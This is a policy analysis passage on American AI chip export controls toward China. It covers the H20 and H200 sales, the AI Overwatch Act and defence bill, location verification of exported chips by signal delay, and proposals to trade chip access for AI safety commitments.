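In its last week, the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy AI chips without licences. In the middle tier, which included most other countries, BIS would pre-approve trusted data centres and cap how much computing power each company could install in each country. China, Russia and a few others faced a presumption of denial. The framework also aimed to limit Chinese access to foreign cloud services and to the trained parameters of the most advanced American models.

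Unlike the Security Fund, the AI Diffusion Framework offered governments a reward they wanted, access to AI chips. But BIS chose the top tier largely from countries that already worked closely with Washington, and it set no criteria that others could meet to join. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

#### Selling the H20 and H200

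Under the H20 deal of August 2025, the US government was to receive 15% of Nvidia's proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, this raised legal doubts because the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and BIS may not charge for export licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 by BIS's measure. BIS put this into effect in January 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

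Beijing then became the bigger obstacle. It required its own import licences, so few H200s had reached China by July. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong was the likely place for them but did not have enough electricity. In November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, according to Bloomberg.

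#### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Congress is now trying to limit the president's freedom to approve such sales. The negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 takes language from the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). All three had been under discussion for months. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that they gained support after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips.

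The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, divides AI chips into two groups, mostly by "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800.

| Chip | Approximate score | Sale to a Chinese company under the April text |
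|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | Possible after Congress has had 30 days' notice; covered because of its fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | Possible after 30 days' notice |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Refused |
| Any new data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | Refused |

The rule in the last row would stop Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the main limit of 21,000. The licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so ByteDance could not avoid it by buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed licence, including the buyer, quantity and conditions, and certify that the buyer does not support China's military or intelligence services.

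According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, an earlier House version lets Congress block a licence within 30 days by passing a joint resolution, as it can for arms sales. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, so the requirement to disclose licences may matter more than the power to block them.

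Negotiators changed at least some of the House committee's text. In January it banned sales of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The December text bans these sales for 18 months, McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld. He added that it would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, which could close the biggest gap in the current rules. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but was dropped from the previous defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, according to Lawfare.

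### What "equivalent" means when Washington sells the chips

American rules on AI chips change too often for an ally to copy them easily. An ally rarely needs such rules for Nvidia's products, because American export law applies to them worldwide. Deciding what an ally should do about its own products is harder.

Since December 2024, American rules have restricted the South Korean company SK hynix from selling stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese companies. But the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that contains six HBM stacks, some of them made by SK hynix. South Korean officials could reasonably ask why the US treats their country's memory as a security risk when sold separately but allows it inside an American chip.

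If Washington's aim is to stop China from making its own chips, it can sell China finished chips and ask the Dutch to withhold scanners without contradicting itself. Huawei could use loose HBM stacks to build its own processors, whereas the stacks in an H200 work only as part of Nvidia's chip. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to equipment. For $60 million, a buyer could get about 2,000 H200s, or one immersion scanner that could help a factory make up to 360,000 processors a year.

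The policy is harder to defend to an ally that restricted its exports because it feared Chinese military AI. Dutch officials worried in 2020 that China would use advanced chips in weapons. If a Chinese buyer can get the finished chips from Nvidia, the Netherlands has given up sales for less protection than it expected. A fair equivalence condition would compare equipment, memory and finished chips separately, and would not require an ally to permit a sale just because the United States did. The MATCH Act mostly avoids the problem because it covers only equipment.

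### How a chip can prove where it is

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill doesn't specify a method, but the leading candidate uses signal delay and the speed of light to limit how far away a chip could be.

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d must satisfy:

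d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler who left a device in Singapore to relay the messages would not shorten the delay, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that several servers can narrow the location further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

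A quick response is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because the network may be congested or the owner may have delayed the signal on purpose. For the system to work, owners must be required to provide quick responses, and officials must investigate chips that keep responding slowly or don't respond.

Smugglers could also use faster connections than the system expects. Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, so an operator might assume a lower speed and draw a smaller circle. A private fibre line could then make a distant chip look close. The operator can prevent this by assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second. This expands the 2-millisecond circle to 300 kilometres, but a circle of that size around Singapore still excludes China.

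The margin of error in location checks based on response time is far too large for Hong Kong, which borders Shenzhen, because a chip moved 30 kilometres across the border might respond only 0.3 milliseconds later. These checks would therefore be weakest for the H200s that Chinese companies reportedly had to keep outside the mainland.

#### Costs, tests and privacy

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about 0.01% of Nvidia's 2025 chip revenue. Engineers have built a basic working version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. No published trial seems to show how often such a system fails against determined smugglers.

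The system can't locate a chip that is in a warehouse or on a ship. It also can't identify who is using a chip or for what, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the location check even if a Chinese developer were renting its computing power. Smugglers could fake a chip's location by extracting its key or taking over a landmark server.

Customers would have to let the operator learn roughly where their chips are and when they are online, though the operator wouldn't need to see their data. Foreign governments may object even to that, particularly if Washington can demand the records. Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 soon after the United States approved it. A more aggressive design, in which chips switch themselves off in restricted countries, would deter smuggling more strongly, but a mistake or a hack could shut down a lawful data centre.

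Officials could combine these checks with physical ones. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has secretly sold 5% of 10,000 chips and officials request 60 at random, the chance that at least one of those 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Embassy staff would still need to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers.

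### Chips in return for safety rules

Some researchers want to use control over chips to make AI development safer, as well as to restrict China. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies form a group. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems at home, share the benefits of safe systems with one another, and use export controls on chips to prevent outsiders from undercutting these rules.

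Later proposals focus on how rivals could verify an agreement they had both signed. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of this technology. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls let officials test location checks and inspections now and use them for an agreement later.

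| | Security Fund | *Chips for Peace* | A verified agreement with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a government must do | Match American export licensing towards China | Regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and help restrict outsiders | Respect agreed limits and allow checks |
| What it gains | A share in joint funding | Benefits from other members' AI, and better access to chips | Confidence that its rivals respect the limits too |
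| Main difficulty | Congress has provided no money | Members must agree on safety rules | Rivals must accept intrusive checks |

Access to chips would be a better reward than the Security Fund's money. The buyer pays for the chips, so Congress doesn't have to, and 50,000 chips at $30,000 each are worth $1.5 billion, three times the whole ITSI Fund. Officials could also withhold the next generation of chips from a country that broke its promises. Section 9905 has no comparable way to hold a partner to its commitments after it joins.

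Access to AI chips is a valuable reward for joining a safety group only while outsiders can't get similar chips elsewhere. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would all have to restrict sales to non-members, which would take much the same agreement that Washington has struggled to get on chipmaking equipment. The group would also need a clearer standard than "substantively equivalent". If members promised to match American AI rules, a new president could suddenly change everyone's obligations. Common written rules with a set review date would avoid this.

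Safety rules are also harder to check than export licences. Officials could use a chip register to enforce a limit on how many chips a company puts in one data centre, but to check whether the company tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, they would need access to records, staff and probably the model itself.

A current American programme and a Senate proposal both reward companies for keeping AI chips secure, but neither requires them to develop AI more safely. Under the programme, which began in 2024, BIS can pre-approve foreign data centres to receive AI chips if they keep inventories and report twice a year. The Senate's AI Overwatch text would exempt trusted American companies from needing licences for many of their data centres abroad, provided they have strong security and keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

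### Will the supply stay concentrated?

Supporters of allied controls argue that the controls keep verification possible. As long as nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few cooperative companies, governments can have those companies add keys, keep registers and report sales. Huawei has no reason to let the US government track its processors. While equipment controls hold down Huawei's output, these methods can cover a larger share of the world's computing power than they otherwise could.

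Critics reply that the controls push China to build a separate supply chain that no allied government can monitor. Some therefore want to sell China more chips so that its companies keep relying on American ones. Supporters of the controls answer that such sales meet demand that Chinese factories cannot yet meet, and that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

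The H200 episode mostly favours the supporters of controls on this point. Beijing restricted imports of a chip that was faster than anything Chinese companies could make in quantity, and Chinese chips gained most of the market. Selling more chips is unlikely to keep China dependent if its government restricts imports. But Beijing made that choice after several years of American restrictions, and without those restrictions it might have been less wary of foreign chips.

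Selling China more chips would also involve a trade-off between tracing its computing power and limiting it. Suppose Chinese companies make the equivalent of 480,000 H200s a year and import another 480,000 with location verification. Half of China's new computing power would then be traceable, but there would be twice as much of it as without the imports. That is bad for anyone who wants to limit Chinese AI and somewhat better for anyone who wants an agreement with Beijing, though inspectors would still need access to the chips made in China.

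Because only a few Chinese factories make advanced chips, inspectors could count the chips there if Beijing consented, much as they could at TSMC. Verification would therefore still be possible with a Chinese supply chain, but Beijing could refuse it. Nuclear inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq, where they checked declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme until the early 1990s.

China's use of foreign equipment gives outsiders one way to check its chip production capacity without Beijing's permission. ASML knows how many immersion scanners it has sold to China, and analysts can use that number to estimate the most chips that Chinese factories could make. The estimate is rough because it depends on yields and on how many scanners print ordinary chips. Once Chinese companies can build a reliable scanner of their own, ASML's sales will no longer set an upper limit. Allied controls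 could bring that point closer, or they could delay it by denying Chinese toolmakers parts and expertise, which would give governments more time to negotiate a better check.
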